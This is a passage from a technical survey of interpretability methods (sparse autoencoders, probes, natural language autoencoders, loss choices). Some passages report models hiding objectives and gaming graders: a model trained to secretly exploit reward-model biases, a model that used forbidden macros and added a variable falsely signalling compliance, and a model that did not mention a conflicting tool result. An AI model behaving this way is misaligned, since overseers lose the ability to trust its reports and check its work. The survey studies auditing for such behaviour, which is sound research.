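Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more practical case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph contained features for "ends in 91" that were already active on the original problem, so the model had apparently worked out the answer before calling the tool. When it wrote its answer, attention drew more strongly on this earlier result than on the tool's output. Its failure to mention the conflict may therefore not have been deliberate concealment.

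Auditing is harder, because the auditor doesn't know which behaviour to explain. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a test case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a Claude 3.5 Haiku variant on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams tried to find the hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, partly by using sparse autoencoders, while the team that could only talk to the model failed.

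Later results make this success look less impressive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an experiment where an AI agent replaced the human teams. The agent succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed when the autoencoder was trained without the documents about the Oxford study. They worry that the autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. In a real audit, such data might be very rare or absent.

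Sparse autoencoders have also helped to explain why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as incorrect medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared latent activations in GPT-4o before and after such training, and picked out the latents that had increased most. The one most closely tied to the bad behaviour was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this latent in the original model produced similar misbehaviour, and suppressing it in the retrained model reduced the misbehaviour. This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders, because the researchers did not need to guess the explanation in advance and then confirmed it with an intervention.

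### Latents against linear probes

A good way to test whether latents are useful is to try them on a task with a measurable result, such as detecting a known property of a text. The standard tool for this task is a linear probe, which computes w·h + b from an activation h, with w and b fitted to labelled examples. A positive result counts as a detection. To use latents instead, one picks the k latents that best separate the labelled examples and fits weights to those alone. If the autoencoder has found the features that the model uses, a few latents should be enough. A detector with so few weights should also be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the examples.

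In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoder latents with a linear probe for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of prompt that the training examples did not cover. The linear probe was almost perfect even on those. No single latent fit the training examples well. Around 20 latents together did, but they performed clearly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

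Latents might do better on properties other than harmful intent, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 datasets. It concentrated on conditions in which latents ought to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differs from the training data. It measured whether adding latents improves the final result for a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on some held-out examples. Latents did best on some datasets, but adding them gave no consistent improvement. They also looked promising at first on a few other tasks, such as spotting badly labelled data, but simpler methods turned out to do about as well.

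These results are less surprising given that the encoder computes the latents from h. The latents can't contain any information that h lacks, and a detector that uses only latents loses whatever is in the error term. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique on a Stanford website, points out that the pressure towards sparsity always causes some loss in practice. Splitting and absorption make detection worse, because they may spread the property over more latents than the detector uses.

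Tests of this kind arguably bear on interpretability in general more than on sparse autoencoders. A probe gets labelled examples of exactly the property it has to find, and it doesn't have to explain anything. Methods for describing a model without knowing what to look for will tend to do worse than probes on these tests, whether or not they use a dictionary. There is some evidence for this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a system by Chalnev that turns activations into written descriptions. The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates in 95.7% of cases, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites another study in which several methods that read activations did no better than reading the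 transcript at predicting whether changing the prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

I think this reply is right, but it narrows the role of sparse autoencoders. Someone who can name a property and collect examples of it should train a probe. The case for latents then depends on finding properties that nobody thought to label, as with the persona latent in GPT-4o, and such successes are much harder to count.

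### Latents in a random network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, a family of open models, and on versions with trained weights replaced by random ones. They then ran the usual automated description and scoring on the features from both. The average scores often did not distinguish the trained networks from the random ones.

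The activations of a network with random weights still depend on the text. Traces of each token's embedding remain in the residual stream, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for a single word such as "Tuesday". The description "the word Tuesday" then predicts the latent's activations almost perfectly and gets a high score, even though the latent reflects only the input rather than anything the model has learned to compute.

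A high average score therefore isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features. The latents of trained models may still have value. Those for abstract properties, such as deception or a type of fictional character, are much harder to explain as traces of individual words, and an average over thousands of latents can hide them. Heap and colleagues recommend including a random network as a control and measuring how abstract the latents are.

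### Reading neurons without a dictionary

People built dictionaries because they couldn't read neurons, but in 2026 several researchers questioned whether that was still true. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced computations directly through feed-forward neurons and concluded that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. They also studied the path from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, which Lindsey and colleagues had traced with transcoders. They reported small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

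Transcoders may relearn many of the neurons in the feed-forward network they are trained to imitate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies transcoder latents whose encoder and decoder directions both line up with those of a single neuron, and whose activations rise and fall with it. A feed-forward network already consists of an encoder, a non-linear function and a decoder, so a transcoder can imitate it by copying its most important neurons. An autoencoder on the residual stream can't do this, because the stream has no neurons.

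Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published on 15 October 2026. He had worked on the OpenAI project that introduced automated descriptions of neurons, and had co-written an influential 2020 paper that presented one neuron as a clear case of polysemanticity. This neuron, in an image model called InceptionV1, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to V shapes. It is also active on foxes' faces, the corners of pool tables and the noses of bullet trains, while rounded shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

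Cammarata thinks most neurons that look polysemantic have grown by what he calls recursive generalisation. A language-model neuron might first respond to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition, by contrast, would mix unrelated features. Cammarata describes a neuron in a recent model that he first took for an arbitrary mixture because it responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When decoded, the addresses contained words with "pr", and so did the Bengali when translated.

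Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives his preliminary estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values count separately) have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

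With 500 neurons, an estimate of 70% has a standard error of only about two percentage points. The main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. The rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects new tools and a different standard as well as better understanding. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He considers the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

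If the definition is loose, a clever enough observer can find a theme in almost any set of examples. "V shapes" is a good hypothesis because it also predicts new cases, including what the neuron should ignore, such as a snail's shell. To assess the 90% figure fairly, researchers would need to test a random sample of neurons in the same way, with descriptions fixed before anyone looks at the new examples. Running the whole procedure on a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did for latents, would also help. Cammarata presents his essay as a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper.

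Nanda also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, according to Hindustan Times. A neuron for pointed objects could take part in something dangerous when combined with an apparently harmless neuron for something else. This worry would remain even if Cammarata is right about single neurons.

Superposition would also still be possible if every neuron had one clear meaning, as the online essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. A feed-forward layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions in which the neurons write to the stream could not all be at right angles. Someone who wants to read the stream would still need a way to separate what the neurons have written there.

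### Reconstruction through written descriptions

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders keep the goal of reconstruction but replace the dictionary with ordinary text. Each consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation h in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise the average of

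‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. The description is made of separate words, so the training signal can't pass back through it in the ordinary way. They use reinforcement learning instead. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on text summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage, and 60 to 80% after the full training. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions,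 shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the words' meaning.

A readable description can still be false. For example, the verbalizer might write that a text about Korean history mentions a particular king when it doesn't. The wrong name still indicates Korean dynasties, which may be enough for the reconstructor to produce something close to the right activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation represents.

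Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common in the descriptions, and that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims were more often right when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other means. Their checks cover only claims about the text, but auditors mostly care about claims about the model's reasoning, for which there is usually no right answer to compare with.

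Other evidence has sometimes backed up such a claim. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, as if the model had taken the user for a native speaker. This suggested that the training data contained translated questions with untranslated answers, and Anthropic's researchers later found such examples.

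Anthropic now uses these tools when it audits its models. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task in which the model was told not to use macros, used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to a grader that the variable might mislead, though the model's written output did not mention one. Bazzani and Mossing report a similar use during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. Sparse autoencoders are still part of this work, since the audit of Opus 4.6 also used graphs of sparse features to check the explanation of the tool calls.

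Auditors especially want to know whether a model is treating a task as a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this flagged 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark, 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. The differences between tests are more informative than the exact percentages, which depend on the method. A false alarm on one token in a thousand would be enough to flag about 5% of transcripts. The method also missed awareness that the model had openly expressed in a blackmail test, because the relevant passage was short and the sample rarely included it.

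The most direct comparison with sparse autoencoders uses the model with the hidden aim of exploiting reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on general text without the documents about the Oxford study and gave them to an AI auditor in various combinations with other tools. Anthropic reports that the auditor found the hidden aim in 12 to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when the auditor had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement. They revealed separate biases, such as a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

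This result is impressive, but the comparison somewhat favors the verbalizer, which started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held knowledge of the Oxford study. The sparse autoencoder had to learn everything from activations on general text. The verbalizer's advantage is real in practice, because an auditor can usually copy the model too, but it's unclear how much of the answer came from the activation and how much from the verbalizer's weights. Success also depended on the layer, as verbalizers trained at a later layer named individual biases but not the general idea. When the auditor could search the pretraining documents alone, it did well without any of these tools, and the verbalizer brought no benefit.

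The compute required limits how widely anyone can use the method. A sparse autoencoder processes an activation with one matrix multiplication, while the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens therefore takes about 5 million tokens of description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full. Training the open version for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end GPUs.

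Training a natural language autoencoder for longer doesn't always make its descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks that resemble auditing. In one, the verbalizer's descriptions had to reveal when a book was written, which the model often got wrong when asked directly. In another, they had to reveal the method the model used to solve a maths problem without writing out its steps. Scores on every task improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, scores on these two tasks fell while the reconstructions continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces useful information with details that better identify the activation.

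They got better results by giving the verbalizer activations from several layers and earlier positions, and by adding a reward for true claims about the text. The reward made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but applying it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges, so they used it only for the last 50 rounds.

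## What reconstruction loss and downstream loss reward

Bazzani and Mossing's natural language autoencoders kept getting better at reconstruction after their descriptions had begun to get less useful. Any trained module can fail this way, because training only improves what the loss measures. Reconstruction loss measures how far a module moves an activation, while downstream loss measures how that movement affects the model's output. The result of using downstream loss depends heavily on which output the experimenter treats as correct.

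### The same error with different weights

A module m changes an activation h by d = m(h) − h. For a sparse autoencoder, d is the error term with its sign reversed. Reconstruction loss is the squared length of d, written d'd, where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. An error of length 1 adds 1 to this loss whichever way it points.

The effect on the output depends on the layers above the module. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes as one number in the activation changes, so a small d changes the logits by about u = Jd. If p is the original distribution over next tokens, the definition of softmax gives

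KL = log Σ pᵢ exp(uᵢ) − Σ pᵢuᵢ

for the KL divergence between the original output and the edited one. When the changes uᵢ are small, this is close to half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability. In matrix form,

KL ≈ ½ u'Fu = ½ d'J'FJd, with F = diag(p) − pp'

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Apart from the factor of one half, this differs from d'd only by the matrix J'FJ in the middle, which weights each direction by how strongly the output responds to it. If the later layers don't use a direction, Jd is zero and an error along it adds nothing to the loss. An error that raises every logit by the same amount also adds nothing, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. An error that affects only a token with a one-in-a-million probability adds almost nothing.

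The formula is exact to second order, even though it uses only first derivatives of the later layers and those layers are far from linear. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains that the layers' curvature enters only through a term that contains the slope of the KL divergence at d = 0, and this slope is zero because the divergence has its minimum there.

### A module with room for one coordinate

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates, a and b, which vary independently around zero with variances 9 and 1. The model chooses between two tokens, and the first token's logit minus the second's is 0.4b, so a has no effect on the output. A module can keep only one coordinate and replaces the other with zero.

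| Coordinate kept | Reconstruction loss | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | about 0.02 nats |
| b | 9 | 0 |

Losing b changes the logit by 0.4b. When the two tokens are about equally likely, the variance formula gives a KL divergence of about ½ × ¼ × (0.4b)², or 0.02b². Since b² averages 1, the average KL divergence is about 0.02 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

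Reconstruction loss is therefore lower for the module that keeps a, even though the output then no longer depends on the text. The module that keeps b has the lower KL divergence.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "objective-metric mismatch" but doesn't measure its size in practice. The mismatch may usually be smaller than in this example. If the logit also contained a term of 0.14a, just over a third of b's weight, both losses would favour keeping a, because a varies three times as widely as b. In a real model, the directions with the most variance may well have some effect on the output.

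Some evidence suggests that the two losses often agree. Gao and colleagues compared autoencoders of different widths with the same number of active latents, and found a clean power-law relationship between squared error and KL divergence. The relationship did not hold in some other comparisons, for example when they changed the number of active latents after training. So squared error may be a good way to rank autoencoders of the same kind, even if all of them use some of their latents for things that hardly affect the output.

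### How uneven the weights are in real models

Language models are far more sensitive to changes in their activations in some directions than in others. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) added random perturbations to activations in GPT-2 and found that a perturbation's effect could vary by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on its direction. A perturbation's length only weakly predicted how much it changed the next-token loss.

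Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, examined J'FJ itself in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how many directions effectively share the output's sensitivity in a given context. The median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's width. The number rose with layer depth.

A module may not be able to discard the other 99%, because the sensitive directions vary with the context. A coordinate with no effect in one sentence may determine the next word in another. A sparse autoencoder has to use one dictionary for all of these contexts.

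The quadratic formula seems accurate for small changes. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared predicted and measured KL divergence in 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The measured value was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the prediction, with a median ratio of 1.000. Shafran and Geva also found close agreement when they shifted activations in random directions.

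In another test, Picozzi switched off single latents of a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-410M 303 times. The formula ranked the resulting KL divergences almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.997), and the latent's activation alone did fairly well (0.896). Consistent with Gao and colleagues' result, the size of a change is a decent guide to its effect when the changes compared are similar in kind, but a poor one when their directions are arbitrary.

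A downstream loss can also hide damage because it averages over whatever text the experimenter uses. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a modified training method with plain squared error on GPT-2. On ordinary text, both kinds of autoencoder preserved the model's output about equally well. On prompts where the model has to choose between two names, which GPT-2 gets right 99.66% of the time, the modified autoencoders were less accurate in all three runs. Such prompts are too rare in ordinary text to affect the average much.

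### Three targets for the output

KL divergence from the original output is one of the downstream losses in common use. It rewards preserving that output. Its minimum is zero, which a module reaches by returning its input unchanged, so training on this loss is pointless unless something stops the module from copying its input.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) trains end-to-end autoencoders in which that obstacle is a sparsity penalty on the latents. The obstacle can also be damage elsewhere in the model. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) adds a small vector to models that set many of their activations to zero, and trains it to bring the output closer to that of the intact model. Its analysis of the last layer shows that the vector corrects errors in proportion to their effect on the output,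 using the same matrix F to weight them.

Next-token loss on ordinary text has a different minimum, because it compares the output with the tokens that actually follow. Suppose a token follows 60% of the time in some kind of sentence, but the model gives it a probability of 50%. A module that raises this probability to 60% improves the model's predictions, lowering the average next-token loss by 0.02. It also makes the output less like the original, raising the KL divergence between them from zero to 0.02.

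In the two-coordinate example, suppose the text depends on a, and the best prediction would use a logit of 0.4b + 0.1a. The frozen layers ignore a, but a module that returns (a, b + 0.25a) supplies the missing term. This is fine if the aim is better predictions, but it is a problem for someone who wants to describe the original model, because the module then includes a computation that the model doesn't do anywhere.

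The two losses have the same minimum if the next tokens follow the model's own probabilities, as they do in text sampled from the model. On human text, their minima can differ. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) describes a related case, in which embeddings and output weights were trained for tokens added to a model's vocabulary. Training them on next-token loss alone increased the KL divergence from the original model. An inserted module is different, and it isn't clear how often adding one makes predictions better than the original model's. A strict limit on active latents leaves little room for improvement, because it already makes it hard for the autoencoder to preserve the information in the original activations.

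Filters are usually trained on next-token loss, using text that shows a wanted behaviour. Of these losses, it is the only one that rewards behaviour that neither the original model nor ordinary text already shows. Its slope at d = 0 is generally not zero. For each logit, the slope is the model's probability for that token, minus 1 if the token is the one that follows. If the wanted token follows and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the slope for its logit is −0.5. Since the logit is 0.4b, the slope for (a, b) is (0, −0.2), so training starts by increasing b.

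A filter trained on downstream loss may keep raising a token's logit past a sensible point. If the wanted token follows every time, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 when the logit rises by 1, to 0.13 when it rises by 2, and keeps falling as the logit rises further. Something else has to limit the change, such as a penalty or a short training run.

For small changes, the wanted effect grows in proportion to the change, while the KL divergence from the original grows with the square of the change. In the example, raising the logit by 1 produces a KL divergence of 0.12 nats (the quadratic formula gives 0.125). Raising it by 0.5 achieves half the effect with about a quarter of the divergence. A small intervention therefore has small side effects relative to its wanted effect.

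The context also limits what a change can achieve. Shafran and Geva use the same mathematics to write the effect on a concept's probability as a product of three factors: how strongly the direction affects the output at all, how much room the context leaves for the concept, and how well the changes in the logits favour the concept's words over others. The room is small if the model gives those words almost no probability. As long as the output stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that their interventions added went to tokens already in the top 2.5%.

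Next-token loss can give a strong training signal even when raising a token's logit barely changes its probability. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the slope of the loss with respect to its logit is −0.999, close to the limit of −1, but raising that logit by 1 only brings the probability to 0.0027. Training on text very unlike what the model would write may therefore push the model a long way before its behaviour visibly changes, and a large push is more likely to disturb other behaviour.

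### Raising one logit by 1

Suppose someone wants to raise the logit in the example by 1 using a sparse autoencoder latent with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). This is the direction that combined Texas with Dallas in the absorption example, and reconstruction loss did not penalize its component along a. Each unit of the latent raises b by 0.8 and the logit by 0.32, so the latent has to increase by 3.125. This raises b by the necessary 2.5, but also raises a by 1.875.

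A vector trained on the output only has to raise b by 2.5. Its a-component has no effect on the loss, so the slope in that direction is zero and training leaves the component wherever it started. If it started at −3, the result is (−3, 2.5). A penalty on the vector's length removes this useless part and leaves (0, 2.5). (A penalty would also shorten the b-component a little, for the same reason that a sparsity penalty shrinks latents, so this is the shortest vector that raises the logit by exactly 1.)

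None of this matters while a has no effect. But suppose that on some other text the choice depends on 0.4a instead of 0.4b:

| Change to the activation | Length | Wanted logit | Logit on the other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent raised by 3.125: (1.875, 2.5) | 3.1 | +1 | +0.75 |
| Vector trained without a length penalty: (−3, 2.5) | 3.9 | +1 | −1.2 |
| Vector trained with a length penalty: (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | +1 | 0 |

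The careless vector does more harm here than the latent, and this harm doesn't show up in the wanted text. Starting training at zero would also have avoided the problem in this simple case. But in a real model the slope is rarely exactly zero in any direction, and accidental patterns in a small set of examples can push a vector in many directions.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive the best direction in general. Write G for J'FJ and q for the slope of whatever score one wants to raise, which is (0, 0.4) in the example. Among all changes that raise the score by ρ, the one with the lowest KL divergence is

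d = ρ G⁺q / (q'G⁺q)

where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, a stand-in for the inverse when some directions have no effect. If every direction counts equally, G is the identity matrix and the formula gives the shortest vector, ρq/(q'q), which is (0, 2.5) here. With the real G, adding any amount of a costs nothing, so the best change isn't unique. The pseudoinverse picks the shortest of the equally good ones, which is again (0, 2.5).

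They tested this on verb endings, such as changing "run" to "runs", and measured how much each method disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens for the same change in the ending. One of the methods was representation fine-tuning, which learns small edits to activations, much as a filter does. In the median case, it disturbed the other tokens 2.7 times as much as the formula did on GPT-2, and about twice as much on two 8-billion-parameter models. The results varied widely, and on the larger models the learned edits disturbed other tokens less than the formula did in nearly 30% of cases. The formula has to be solved again for each prompt, which takes a few hundred partial runs of a large model, so it is more useful as a standard for other methods than as a substitute for a filter.

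A more basic limitation of a length penalty is that it only discourages changes that contribute little to the wanted behaviour. Suppose the wanted logit were 0.3a + 0.4b. The shortest vector that raises it by 1 would be (1.2, 1.6), which points in the latent's direction and raises 0.4a by 0.48 on the other text. The vector (0, 2.5) is longer but leaves 0.4a unchanged. Training would produce it if the loss included the KL divergence from the original output on that other text.

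Picozzi tried something close to this. He learned a change from four prompts, chose its direction using J'FJ averaged over four reference prompts, and applied it to new prompts. Compared with a change that treated all directions equally and had the same effect on the original four prompts, it disturbed continuations of the reference prompts about a third to a sixth as much. But those reference prompts had also determined the weighting, so the improvement could be much smaller on other text.

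Directions with no effect on the output are also a problem for a sparse autoencoder trained only on KL divergence from the original model's output. In the example, the autoencoder could return any value for a and still have zero KL divergence. Many different sets of features can produce the same output, which is partly why Braun and colleagues add a penalty for errors in the activations of later layers.

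### Data, computation and reuse

The losses also differ in what they need for training:

| Loss | Text | Computation for a training step | What the result is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Any text, no labels | Stored activations from one layer | Many tasks |
| KL divergence from the original output | Any text, no labels | Original and edited runs, and a backward pass through the later layers | Many tasks |
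| Next-token loss on ordinary text | Any text, which supplies its own next tokens | An edited run and a backward pass through the later layers | Many tasks |
| Next-token loss on text with the wanted behaviour | Examples of that behaviour | An edited run and a backward pass through the later layers | One behaviour |

Training on downstream loss requires a backward pass from the model's output to the module. Reconstruction loss doesn't, and the experimenter can reuse the same stored, shuffled activations to train autoencoders with other widths or levels of sparsity. With a downstream loss, the experimenter can't shuffle single tokens from different documents, because attention in the later layers needs whole sequences.

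Karvonen (2025) estimates in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that training six autoencoders end-to-end at a middle layer can take up to 48 times as much language-model computation as training them on reconstruction loss. End-to-end training uses two forward passes and a backward pass, which together take about four times as much computation as one forward pass. Running the whole model instead of stopping halfway doubles this, and collecting activations separately for each autoencoder multiplies it by six. The estimate excludes the computation for training the autoencoders themselves. Braun and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small, report that end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long overall.

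Comparing whole distributions also takes a lot of memory. For a text of 1,024 tokens, Gemma outputs about 262 million probabilities, nearly a tenth of the number of weights in the smallest Gemma 2 model. In *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) avoid this when training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To keep the model close to the original, they compare the strongest latents of a sparse autoencoder in the two models instead of the output distributions, and they compute the original model's values in advance. They train the model's own weights rather than a filter, but the same approach could in principle keep a filter from changing too much.

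Each training step on a downstream loss takes a lot of compute, but a filter has far fewer weights than an autoencoder and may need far fewer steps. Getting suitable text is often harder than supplying the compute. Someone has to write, collect or generate examples that show the desired behaviour but don't share some other feature, such as an unusual length or tone, that the filter could also learn.

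Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels, but anyone who wants to change a particular behaviour still has to find a suitable latent, and usually needs examples to do so. These examples only have to identify one latent in the autoencoder's existing dictionary, whereas a filter's examples determine every parameter in the filter. Changing ten behaviours takes ten filters, each with its own examples and training run, but one autoencoder can serve for all ten if its dictionary happens to contain a good direction for each.

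## Training a sparse autoencoder on the model's output

An end-to-end sparse autoencoder is meant to avoid using latents for directions that don't affect the model's output. It has the same encoder, decoder and pressure to use few latents as the standard design, and differs only in its loss.

### Three losses

Braun and colleagues compared three ways to train the same autoencoder. Local training minimises the original sparse autoencoder loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. End-to-end training puts the copy ĥ in place of h, runs the remaining layers and minimises

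L_e2e = KL + λ Σ fᵢ

where KL is the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the autoencoder. No term compares ĥ with h. The last version adds a comparison at later layers:

L_e2e+downstream = KL + λ Σ fᵢ + c Σₖ ‖ĥₖ − hₖ‖²

Here hₖ is the activation at a later layer k in the original run, ĥₖ is the activation at that layer when the autoencoder is in place, and c is a weight that the experimenter sets. The sum leaves out the autoencoder's own layer, so the autoencoder can drop parts of h that don't matter, but the later computation has to resemble the original.

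This freedom is limited because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If the autoencoder drops a coordinate that no later layer uses, the coordinate is also missing at the next layer, where the extra term penalises its absence. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage features that matter less for the output.

### Fewer latents for the same damage

They trained autoencoders with 46,080 latents on GPT-2 small, using about 410 million tokens of web text. For a detailed comparison at layer 6, they picked three that increased the model's next-token loss by similar amounts:

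| Training | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in next-token loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

A loss increase of 0.145 lowers the probability of the actual next token by about 13% on a typical token. At that increase, end-to-end training needed 40% as many active latents as local training. End-to-end training with the downstream term needed 53% as many and increased the loss slightly less. With the number of active latents held fixed instead, both end-to-end versions increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the local version. Results were similar at layers 2 and 10, and in a tiny model trained on simple stories.

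End-to-end training took 3.3 times as long as local training at layer 2 but only 1.9 times as long at layer 10. An early layer has more layers above it for the training signal to pass through, while local training can stop at the autoencoder's layer. The extra time doesn't seem to explain the better results, since local autoencoders didn't noticeably improve when Braun and colleagues doubled the training data or increased the number of latents to 76,800.

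At layer 10, for example, Braun and colleagues mapped the two dictionaries and found a region with 593 latents from the local autoencoder and only 2 from the one with downstream reconstruction. These latents had no common theme, but their decoder directions all pointed away from the direction in which activations vary most. The model hardly uses this direction except at the first token. At every position after the first, they replaced the activation's component along it with the component from another text, and the output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats, the smallest change among the 30 directions with the most variance. The local autoencoder still reproduced this component accurately because it accounts for so much of the squared error.

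Those 593 latents are about 2% of the 33,000 that the local autoencoder used at that layer, so this one direction can't account for the whole difference. Feature splitting also seems to contribute. At layer 6, the local autoencoder had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the autoencoder with downstream reconstruction had latents that responded to "by" in a broad range of contexts. The local autoencoder's decoder directions were also closer to their nearest neighbours on average, as expected if more of them were fragments of the same feature.

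The end-to-end latents were no harder to describe. Braun and colleagues used the usual automated method to describe and score about 200 latents from each autoencoder, comparing local training with the version of end-to-end training that includes downstream reconstruction. The scores were about equal when the autoencoders had similar numbers of active latents. When the loss increases were similar, the end-to-end latents scored higher at layers 2 and 6 and about the same at layer 10. But the test used only the passages that activate each latent most strongly, so the scores may not hold for weaker activations.

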